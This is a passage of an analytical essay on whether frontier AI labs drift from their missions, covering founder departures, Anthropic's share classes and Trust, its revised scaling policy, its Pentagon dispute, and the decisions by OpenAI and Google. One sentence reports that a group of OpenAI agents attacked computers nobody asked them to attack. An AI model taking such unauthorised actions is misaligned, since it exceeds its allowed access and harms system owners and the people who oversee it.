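| OpenAI | 11 | 3 | August 2024 | 8.7 years |
| xAI | 12 | 6 | February 2026 | 2.6 years |
| Thinking Machines | 6 | 3 | January 2026 | 11 months |
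| Safe Superintelligence | 3 | 2 | July 2025 | 1 year |

OpenAI looks worse in the table than it should, because it is the oldest lab there and its founders have had longer to leave. It also used the term "founding member" broadly in 2015, applying it to several engineers and researchers who left within a few years. OpenAI lost an average of 14% of its remaining founders each year, a lower rate than SignalFire's figures imply for its ordinary staff. The three founders still there in August 2024 were Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Wojciech Zaremba.

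The departures from the younger labs had more to do with competition for talent. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines in early 2025. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta that October, and Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026. Daniel Gross left Safe Superintelligence for Meta in mid-2025, and his co-founder Ilya Sutskever took over as chief executive. Large offers from rivals can evidently break up a founding team before its lab has developed much of a culture.

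OpenAI's history gives some reason to doubt that founders prevent drift. The lab began as a non-profit and created a profit-making arm in 2019. Three of its founders, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever, were still there, and Brockman and Sutskever wrote the announcement. They argued that the lab needed billions of dollars to pursue its mission, and they may well have been right. But if this was the start of OpenAI's drift, founders who stayed were responsible for it.

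Elon Musk kept firm control of xAI while at least half of his co-founders left. The company registered in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, a status that carries a legal commitment to public benefit. CNBC later reported that xAI had given up this status within about a year, by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose.

DeepMind's founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, gave up their votes when they sold the company to Google in 2014, but they stayed for a long time afterwards. Suleyman left Google in 2022, and Hassabis remained chief executive until August 2026. The founders could argue for more autonomy, but Google's executives could refuse it, as the earlier dispute over DeepMind's independence showed. Founders who stay without votes can still shape a lab's research and hiring, but they can't stop its owner from changing its purpose.

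### Anthropic's classes of share

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and its founders kept more power by separating votes from ownership. Companies often do this when they go public. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock.

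| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share on general matters, up to 49.9% in total | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company of the seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | None |
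| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose. The founders' company, Founder LLC, holds the single Class F share. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

The prospectus gives enough figures to estimate how far the founders' votes exceed their ownership. Anthropic put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. The seven founders own about 1.7 billion, or 10%. If they all keep their pledges, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Lichtenberg calculates that they could give away 98% of their shares without losing that majority, which would leave them with about 0.2% of the company.

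Class F lets founders give away shares while keeping their votes. Without it, a founder could reasonably say that they had to keep the money to protect the mission. But the arrangement also removes a useful discipline, because a founder with almost no money in the company has almost nothing to lose financially from a bad decision. They would still care about their reputation and about what happens to the causes that hold their old shares.

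The plan would give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Whatever the founders did for the company's culture in its first five years, they did without that power, and Class F is far too new to have a track record.

### Who can overrule whom

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*, asks who can say no when Anthropic's commercial interests conflict with its mission. That depends on who is on each side.

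Suppose Anthropic is holding back a profitable model for safety reasons, and investors propose a resolution to release it. The resolution fails if the founders oppose it, even if every outside shareholder supports it. Investors can still sell their shares, complain publicly or sue, and a low share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and keep staff.

Any four of the seven founders can decide how Founder LLC votes (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Four people who together own less than 6% of the company could therefore outvote everyone else, including the other three founders.

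If the founders can't reach a majority, Founder LLC has to divide its votes in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders. In the example, if 60% of the Class A votes favoured releasing the model, 60% of the founders' votes would too, and the resolution would pass. Seven founders can fail to reach a majority only if someone abstains or they split more than two ways. Once one founder has left, the remaining six can also split three against three. Outside investors therefore have the most power when the founders disagree, which gives the founders a reason to settle their differences in private.

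The Trust elects most of the directors, and a board can dismiss a chief executive. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over strategy or daily management, so they can't order Anthropic to withhold a model. They would have to choose directors who would do it, or replace directors who wouldn't. A lab can release a model in an afternoon, before the trustees could change the board.

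The Trust can also weaken its own position by leaving seats empty. Before the flotation, the board had seven seats, four of them for directors chosen by the Trust. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that one of these directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May 2026 and that the Trust had not replaced him by early October. That left the two Amodeis, one director elected by investors and three chosen by the Trust. For about five months, the Trust's directors therefore made up half the board instead of the intended majority, and Dario Amodei, as chief executive, could break a three–three tie unless he had a conflict of interest.

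Stockholders may also be able to get rid of the Trust. Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough supermajority of them could change it without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, and loops could only presume that it allowed some large majority of stockholders to dissolve the Trust.

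Class F makes it harder for outside investors to overrule the Trust, since they can't win a majority of the general vote if the founders oppose them. But it may make it easier for the founders. Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the Trust if employees side with them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) had earlier relayed a report that the employees' shares would break ties on some corporate issues.

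In a serious conflict between the founders and the Trust, employees could therefore have the decisive vote. They are in some ways well placed to judge, because they know the company and many understand the risks. But nearly all of OpenAI's staff took the chief executive's side against the board in 2023, and Anthropic's staff would have similar reasons to side with the founders. They work for the founders, own valuable shares and may have heard from Amodei every two weeks but never from a trustee. If the founders wanted to weaken a safety rule, they would find it hardest to overrule the Trust at a company whose employees were used to disagreeing with them and winning.

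### What happens as the founders leave

Class F disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in Founder LLC for 90 days. If each founder has a 10% chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others, the chance that at least three remain after ten years is about 46%. If they leave at the 14% annual rate of OpenAI's founders, it falls to 19%. Founder control could last well into the 2030s, but it probably won't outlast the founders' careers.

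The founders' voting control could become very concentrated before it ends. When only three founders remain, two of them are a majority and can direct 50.1% of the general vote. The argument that several founders check one another is much weaker for two people than for seven.

Dina reports that the founders can also name ranked successors and keep the names confidential. This is sensible protection against accidents, since several founders could be on the same plane. But if founders have to be trusted personally, it matters a good deal who succeeds them, and nobody outside can judge whether the successors share the founders' commitment. An heir who has never worked at a lab would also lack the experience that is supposed to justify the special votes.

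Once Class F is gone, Anthropic will divide its board into three groups of similar size, each serving three-year terms. KSL notes that companies once favoured such staggered boards as a defence against hostile takeovers. If the Trust still chose four of seven directors, and the other three seats fell in different groups, an investor who bought most of the Class A shares would need three annual meetings to fill those three seats, and the directors it chose would still be a minority of the board.

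The Trust would then be the most powerful body at Anthropic. In November 2026 its trustees were Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on security. A fifth seat was empty. Mowshowitz describes the Trust as a good-governance body, not an AI safety body. Its members seem well qualified to notice if executives hide bad news or ignore national security, but they may have to rely on Anthropic's staff to tell them whether a model is dangerous.

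The trustees choose their own successors and have no financial stake in the company, so the share price gives them little reason to drift from its mission. But a small group that always chooses people it respects can slowly become more conventional without anyone intending it.

### What the Stanford study found about founders

The best research on founders' influence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies. From 1994, the sociologists James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton followed nearly 200 young technology firms in Silicon Valley. They asked founders about their original ideas of why people would stay, how the firm would choose them and how it would coordinate their work.

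The founders gave three kinds of answer to each of the first two questions and four kinds to the last, which makes 36 possible combinations. Many of the founders gave one of the same five combinations.

| Model | Why people stay | What the firm hires for | How it coordinates work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Attachment to the company and colleagues | Fit with the culture | Peers and shared values |
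| Star | Interesting work | Exceptional talent | Professional standards |
| Engineering | Interesting work | Specific skills | Peers and shared values |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Specific skills | Formal rules |
| Autocracy | Pay | Specific skills | Orders from the boss |

Anthropic's culture interviews and talk of low egos put it closest to the commitment model. OpenAI, as Calvin French-Owen described it, looks more like a mix of the star and engineering models.

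Baron and Hannan reported in *Organizational Blueprints for Success in High-Tech Start-Ups* (2002) that none of the commitment firms had failed and that these firms were the most likely to go public. Star firms, however, gained value faster after listing. Founders' early choices evidently matter for years, and hiring for fit can be a good business strategy.

Only a minority of the firms used this model, so the true failure rate may not be zero. If there were 25 of them, for example, a true rate of up to about 11% would still be consistent with seeing no failures. The researchers also asked founders to recall their original plans, sometimes years later, and a founder whose company had become close-knit and successful might remember having always wanted it that way.

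*Labor Pains* (2001) found that more employees left when a company changed its model, and that the longest-serving ones were particularly likely to go. Revenue then grew more slowly at firms with high turnover. A lab whose new chief executive replaced a commitment model with formal rules and individual bonuses could therefore lose the people who remembered why it started. Founders who stay can help prevent this by keeping the model stable, though fast growth may force them to change it.

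The study can't show whether founders keep a company faithful to a public purpose, because the researchers measured failure, flotation, turnover and growth, and a lab can do well on all four by abandoning its mission. If Anthropic dropped every safeguard that slowed it down and doubled its revenue, it would count as a success. The firms in the study were also far smaller than today's labs, and their employees were committed mostly to the company and its people. Employees who are deeply attached to a company may accept a change in its purpose if that keeps it in business.

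### Founders can be wrong together

Seven founders could be a safeguard against one person's bad judgement. Suppose each has a 70% chance of being right about a difficult safety decision and decides independently. A majority will then be right 87% of the time. If loyalty leads them all to follow whoever speaks first, the figure drops to 70%, the same as with a single founder.

Shared mistakes are worse. If the founders all rely on the same misleading test, so that each has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority will be right just 29% of the time. Anthropic's founders all came from OpenAI, have heard many of the same arguments for years and have bet their careers on the idea that a careful lab should build dangerous technology before a careless one does. They would therefore find it hard to notice if that idea were wrong.

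Their personal ties make independence harder. Daniela Amodei chairs the board responsible for supervising her brother and fellow founder, and she works under him as president. She also sits on the committee that handles board nominations and corporate governance. According to KSL, Nasdaq would normally require independent directors on that committee, but exempts Anthropic because the Trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company". The Trust's power was meant to keep the board independent of commercial pressure, but it has also allowed an executive to help choose and organise the board.

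Defenders could reply that close colleagues are often the most honest critics, because people who trust each other can call a plan terrible without fearing for the relationship, whereas a director who meets the chief executive four times a year may prefer to be polite. This is a fair point, and the founders did leave OpenAI together after disagreeing with its leaders. But there seems to be no public record of the seven splitting over an important decision, so outsiders can't tell whether they argue hard in private or rarely disagree.

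Founders who hold enough votes can carry out their decisions, wise or not, over the objections of other shareholders. Mark Zuckerberg's majority of the votes at Meta let him keep funding virtual reality through more than $70 billion in operating losses, despite years of complaints from investors. The same control would let Anthropic's founders refuse to release a dangerous model that their shareholders demanded, or release one that most of their shareholders wanted to stop.

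Lichtenberg cites a more favourable figure from Ritter. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of stock have beaten comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founders with unusually promising companies can demand more votes, which may explain much of the difference. High returns are also weak evidence of safety, since a lab could earn them by taking risks that fall mostly on other people.

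The founders' votes are most useful against outside pressure. If Anthropic's founders want to hold back and investors don't, the Class F votes could decide the outcome. They can't help when the founders themselves decide to loosen a rule, as they did when Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy with all seven still at the company. In that case only the Trust is well placed to resist the founders, and they may be able to override it with their employees' support. Anthropic could make an override harder by delaying its effect for a year after the vote and by letting the trustees present their objections to the whole staff beforehand.

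## Decisions that set the mission against money or speed

Every frontier lab says it wants AI to benefit humanity, so that claim doesn't show which labs mean it. A decision that sacrifices revenue, speed or access to a powerful customer is better evidence, because a lab that only professed the mission would usually avoid the sacrifice. If a lab is drifting from its mission, the first sign should be that it stops making sacrifices it once said it would make.

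### How much a sacrifice can show

Suppose an outsider thinks a lab has an even chance of being committed to its mission. The table uses invented figures for how often committed and uncommitted labs would take each action. After seeing the lab take an action, the outsider's new estimate is the percentage for committed labs divided by the sum of the two percentages.

| What the lab does | Committed labs | Uncommitted labs | New estimate that the lab is committed |
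|---|---|---|---|
| States its mission | 99% | 95% | 51% |
| Makes a cheap sacrifice | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Makes an expensive sacrifice | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Declines an expensive sacrifice | 40% | 90% | 31% |

Giving up a lot of money or speed for the mission is strong evidence that a lab is committed to it, while stating the mission is very weak evidence. Refusing such a sacrifice is less strong evidence against commitment than making one is for it, because committed people may sincerely believe the sacrifice would achieve nothing.

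Labs also advertise the sacrifices they make and keep quiet about those they decline. A fair test therefore has to start from what a lab promised and ask the same questions each time:

- What exactly did the lab promise?
- What would it have cost to keep the promise?
- What did the lab do?
- What reason did it give?
- Did it tell its staff beforehand?

Without a written promise, outsiders can't tell whether an alleged betrayal was a broken commitment or a misunderstanding. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly got the impression from talking to Dario Amodei that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. Anthropic's Claude 3 models did push it in March 2024, but some employees have said that holding back was never an explicit policy.

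### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, by contrast, was in writing. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic dropped that commitment in version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026. It now separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In its announcement, Anthropic described its detailed plans for security and alignment as public goals that it would grade itself on, rather than "hard commitments". The new version has an appendix on Anthropic's commitments related to competitors. *Time* reported that the company would still delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk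 of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic gave three reasons. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but passing didn't prove they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. Second, governments had been slow to act. Third, one company might not be able to achieve the safeguards for the most capable models on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called protection against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

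The last reason is the most persuasive, because a company that kept such a promise might have to stop training frontier models indefinitely while its rivals carried on. But a pledge to pause until safeguards are ready matters only when they aren't ready, and Anthropic withdrew its pledge after concluding that they probably wouldn't be.

If Anthropic had kept the pledge, it could have lost its place at the frontier, and with it most of its business. It never had to make that sacrifice, because it changed the policy before its models reached the higher levels. It did keep the less demanding part of the pledge. In May 2025 it introduced the safeguards that the policy required for models that might help people make chemical or biological weapons, at what it called reasonable cost. But about a week earlier, it had narrowed the security standard to exclude some threats from its own insiders.

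Anthropic deserves some credit for making the larger change openly. It wrote that it could have defined the higher safeguards to make compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Outsiders might not have noticed a looser definition, but many noticed this change and considered it a breach of the company's commitments, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The Wall Street Journal attributed the change to competitive pressure, an explanation Mowshowitz thought oversimplified but not wrong.

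There seems to be no public account of whether most staff could comment on the new version before it came out. Anthropic then revised it three more times by the end of May. Many of those changes may have been small, but the rules don't constrain Anthropic very tightly if it can rewrite them every month.

### The Pentagon's demand

On the day Anthropic published its weaker policy, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, and defended a different promise. Anthropic had already loosened its terms for national security customers, but its contracts still barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February, according to a summary of the court record in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. Amodei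 argued publicly that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance was incompatible with democratic values.

President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon declared Claude a supply-chain risk and, on 6 March, gave its staff 180 days to remove it from their systems.

Anthropic has since won one case and lost another:

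- In August, a federal district judge called the government's measures "illegal and baseless", according to the Associated Press' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The judge found that the administration had punished the company for protected speech and barred it from enforcing them, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported.
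- On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. The law behind the exclusion sends challenges directly to this court and bars other courts from hearing them.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. The court hadn't decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

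The legal dispute also affects how much the refusal shows about Anthropic. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon excluded the company for rejecting an essential contract term, not for supporting regulation of AI. If so, Anthropic could have avoided the loss by signing. But if the district judge was right that the government was retaliating for criticism, signing might not have ended the hostility.

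The direct loss was a Pentagon contract awarded in July 2025 and worth up to $200 million, a small sum for a company that made $16.8 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The indirect losses could be much larger. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic told investors that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

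Anthropic also benefited from refusing. Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's US store within days, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court. But when Amodei refused, Hegseth had already made the threat explicit, and Amodei couldn't have counted on any of these benefits. So the refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic's leaders will accept a serious loss to keep some promises. Staff had little reason to feel ambushed, because the company was keeping to its existing terms.

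These two limits are narrow, however. Anthropic was willing to help the military in many other ways, and the dispute didn't require it to slow its research. A lab can still train the world's best model after losing the Pentagon as a customer, but it can't expect to do so after pausing for a year.

### Promises to slow down

Amodei went further in September 2026, during preparations for the share sale. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to slow the improvement of AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. He was worried that AI was speeding up its own development, and that a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers nobody had asked them to attack.

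He promised much less than the headline suggested. He proposed that labs admit outside evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments negotiate with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to doing only the first on its own, and did so in October when it admitted METR's staff.

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down on its own beyond admitting the evaluators. He also found that the core business plan was to use AI to improve AI, and that Anthropic warned it would lose to rivals if the plan failed. The company was thus telling investors that it depended on the process its chief executive wanted to restrain.

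But the prospectus also disclosed that Anthropic had actually delayed the start of training on a new model by more than a month to make it harder to steal, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei described what was probably the same delay in more detail. Anthropic had moved the start from November to January and would wait longer if its safety work wasn't good enough by then, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He said that no incident had caused the delay and that it had freed people to work on security and to find and fix more than 18,000 problems in internal systems. The company had also paused the general release of new frontier models.

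Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A lab with a three-month lead would lose about half of it in six weeks.

Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, thinks the delay achieves much less than that comparison implies. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly understated the effect. Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait for the next big training run. If that is right, Anthropic also gives up less of its lead than the six weeks suggest. The delay could still be worthwhile, since its main purpose was to protect the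 model from theft and improve its alignment.

Amodei made another commitment in the same essay. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it to improve later models. He recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days, so his own company is doing between a sixth and a quarter of what he thinks everyone should do. Lifland's estimates suggest how much the difference matters:

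| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume that the rule stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress. Anthropic calls its version an experiment. A company acting alone has a reasonable excuse for waiting less time than it would under a law that also bound its rivals, but the shorter wait also means it gives up less. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently weren't alarmed, though other news may have contributed to the rise.

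### OpenAI's structure, mission statement and safety teams

OpenAI has been making decisions of this kind for longer, and they touch its legal form as well as its research.

| Subject | Earlier position | What OpenAI did | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate form | From 2019, a cap on investors' returns, starting at 100 times their money, with the non-profit receiving the rest | Removed the caps in October 2025 but left the non-profit in control, with a stake of about 26% | It needed far more capital, and investors wanted ordinary shares |
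| Mission wording | AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" | Left out "safely" and the words about financial return in its tax filing for 2024 | Apparently none in public |
| Superalignment team | 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023 | Closed the team in May 2024, after ten months | It wanted to spread the work across its research teams |
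| Mission Alignment team | No promise about how long it would last | Closed the team in February 2026, after about 16 months | Routine reorganisation |

The restructuring is the easiest of these decisions to put a dollar figure on. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, led a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025, but the total could have fallen to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. Few companies would give up $20 billion to keep a promise about profits they might never make. The cap on investors' returns only mattered if AI became so lucrative that they earned vast multiples of their money, but OpenAI was founded to prepare for that future. If it comes, money that would have gone to the non-profit will go to shareholders.

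OpenAI's original plan, announced in December 2024, would also have ended the non-profit's control. The company dropped that part in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The non-profit still appoints the company's directors, and its stake was worth about $130 billion when the restructuring took effect, so OpenAI can fairly say the non-profit has far more to spend on the public good than before. But the two attorneys general did more to preserve its control than anything documented about OpenAI's internal culture. Employees did have plenty of notice, because the company published its plan ten months before completing the restructuring.

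Critics probably make too much of the new mission wording. OpenAI's 2018 charter already gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity", and the shorter version in the tax filing matches it. After removing its caps on profit, OpenAI also couldn't honestly call itself unconstrained by a need for financial return. Changing the wording didn't require the company to choose between its mission and money or speed, so it adds little to what the restructuring already showed about its priorities.

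Closing the Superalignment team is more serious because OpenAI had promised it computing power that could otherwise have gone to products, and the team had struggled to get it. OpenAI's explanation about spreading the work could be true, since safety researchers may have more influence inside a product team than in a separate group. But a separate team with a fixed share of computing power makes it easy to check whether a lab is keeping its promise. Once the researchers scattered, outsiders had no simple way to find out how much of that power went to safety work.

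OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, a group of six or seven people who helped staff and the public understand the company's mission. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became OpenAI's chief futurist, and the others moved to different teams. Keeping such a small team would have cost OpenAI almost nothing, so saving money can't have been much of the reason for closing it. The closure may have been an ordinary reorganisation, as the company said, or a sign that leaders no longer thought the mission needed explaining.

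### Google and weapons

In June 2018, after staff protests over Project Maven, Google published principles that listed uses of AI it promised not to pursue, including weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. It initially gave up potential business to keep that promise. That October it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its principles. The sacrifice was smaller than the contract's value suggests, since Google also lacked some of the required security certifications and might well have lost.

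On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead. Google instead promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. These are good principles, but they are less help than a ban on weapons to a sales team deciding which contracts to turn down, because almost any contract can be made to fit them.

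Google could have afforded to keep the ban. Later that year the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which is less than 0.1% of the $350 billion in revenue that Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned in 2024. Google may have expected much larger defence contracts to follow, or its leaders may have changed their minds about helping democratic governments. The small sum makes greed a less convincing explanation, but it also makes it harder to argue that circumstances forced Google to drop the ban.

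Parul Koul, a Google engineer who leads the Alphabet Workers Union, told WIRED that the company had dropped its commitment without input from employees. The change must have been particularly awkward for DeepMind. *Time* has reported that when DeepMind's leaders sold the company to Google in 2014, they obtained a promise that nobody would use their technology for military purposes or surveillance. One of those leaders co-signed the 2025 post explaining the new policy.

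Google's old ban was broader than the limits Anthropic defended in 2026. Google had ruled out AI whose main purpose was to injure people, while Anthropic objected to weapons that act without human control. Anthropic, which now looks like the strictest lab on military work, therefore accepts jobs that Google would have refused in 2018. OpenAI had also removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024.

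### Two readings of the record

Critics see these decisions as steps towards behaving like any other technology company. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, listed nine of Anthropic's actions that troubled him. They included $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on automating AI research, the revised RSP and a remark that "you can't do safety from second place". According to Mowshowitz, Amodei replied with a list of expensive choices that had made AI safer. It included supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, strictly filtering questions about biology, delaying the Mythos model, refusing to sell to companies based in China and standing up to the Pentagon.

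Both lists are largely accurate, and they are more compatible than either man suggested. In most of Amodei's examples, Anthropic lost revenue or political favour, while many of Calvin's concern how fast and how big Anthropic is trying to grow. A company willing to give up money but not its place at the frontier would act in the ways both lists describe. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic's sacrifices were substantial, but thinks that in several cases other legitimate considerations compelled it to make them.

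Amodei doesn't regard this as drift. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a responsible company pushes its rivals to raise their standards, and has more influence over them when it is ahead. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the field. His argument has some support, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to the RSP within months of Anthropic publishing the first one. But someone who believes the argument can use it to justify nearly any step that keeps the company ahead. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI couldn't be built safely, but he hasn't said what evidence would convince him.

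Some former allies have stopped trusting this reasoning. Nolan reported that prominent people in AI safety openly broke with Anthropic in the months before the share sale, and that the protest on the day it went public drew more than 100 people. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded a company that sets safety benchmarks, said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the "most likely company to get everyone killed".

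Adler didn't say how many researchers he meant, and they could be afraid even without any drift in the company's values. A lab becomes more dangerous as its models improve, and the leading lab may build the most dangerous models first. Some critics never accepted that safety-minded people should build frontier AI, so they would have objected to Anthropic's success in any case. Others supported Anthropic because they expected it to stop if necessary, and they have a stronger complaint now that the pause pledge is gone.

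Commercial motives are equally hard to rule out when Anthropic calls for caution. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that the company was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it down. A limit that applied to every lab could help preserve Anthropic's lead. The proposal may still be right, but the company would give up less under it than a lab in third place would.

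### Telling drift from honest revision

People who revise a promise honestly should be willing to restore it when their reasons no longer apply. Anthropic said it dropped its pause pledge because governments were slow to act and rivals were unrestrained. Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for restrictions on AI, so that explanation could be tested quite soon. If Congress required every frontier lab to stop when its safeguards were inadequate, Anthropic should welcome the rule. If it lobbied for exceptions instead, competition was probably not the only reason it dropped the pledge. Google's explanation is much harder to test because countries are unlikely to stop competing over AI.

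The direction of the changes matters too. If a lab's revisions were independent and as likely to tighten its promises as to loosen them, five in a row would all loosen them about 3% of the time. Real revisions aren't independent, since one change in circumstances can affect several promises, and some revisions do both. When Anthropic gave up the pause pledge, for example, it also introduced its Risk Reports and the outside reviews of them. Each change therefore has to be weighed by its burden on the lab, because a long report takes months of staff time, while an open-ended pause could threaten the company's survival.

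Anthropic has at least once taken a stricter position on regulation after criticism. In October, Calvin complained that the bill Anthropic was circulating in Congress would override significant parts of state law. By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. This change is some evidence against a steady drift towards the commercial norm, though an embarrassing leak of the bill may also have prompted it.

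Internal records from before a decision would be better evidence than any public explanation. Leaders' stated reasons for rewriting the RSP are believable if they discussed the ambiguous biology tests for months before deciding to rewrite it, but not if they first decided that a pause would hurt the company too much and then looked for reasons. METR's staff could help check this if their access covers such records.

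In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) suggests that investors find out whether the authority to pause a release would remain in place after a missed revenue target. Anthropic has so far made its sacrifices during extraordinary growth, when a lost contract or a six-week delay was easier to bear. A lab that held back a profitable model after a weak quarter would be giving up money it badly needed.

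The decision whether to start training in January is a more immediate test. Anthropic could publish beforehand which security and alignment results would make it wait longer, and let METR check them. If it starts on schedule without doing so, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the work was finished or the company had waited as long as it was willing to.
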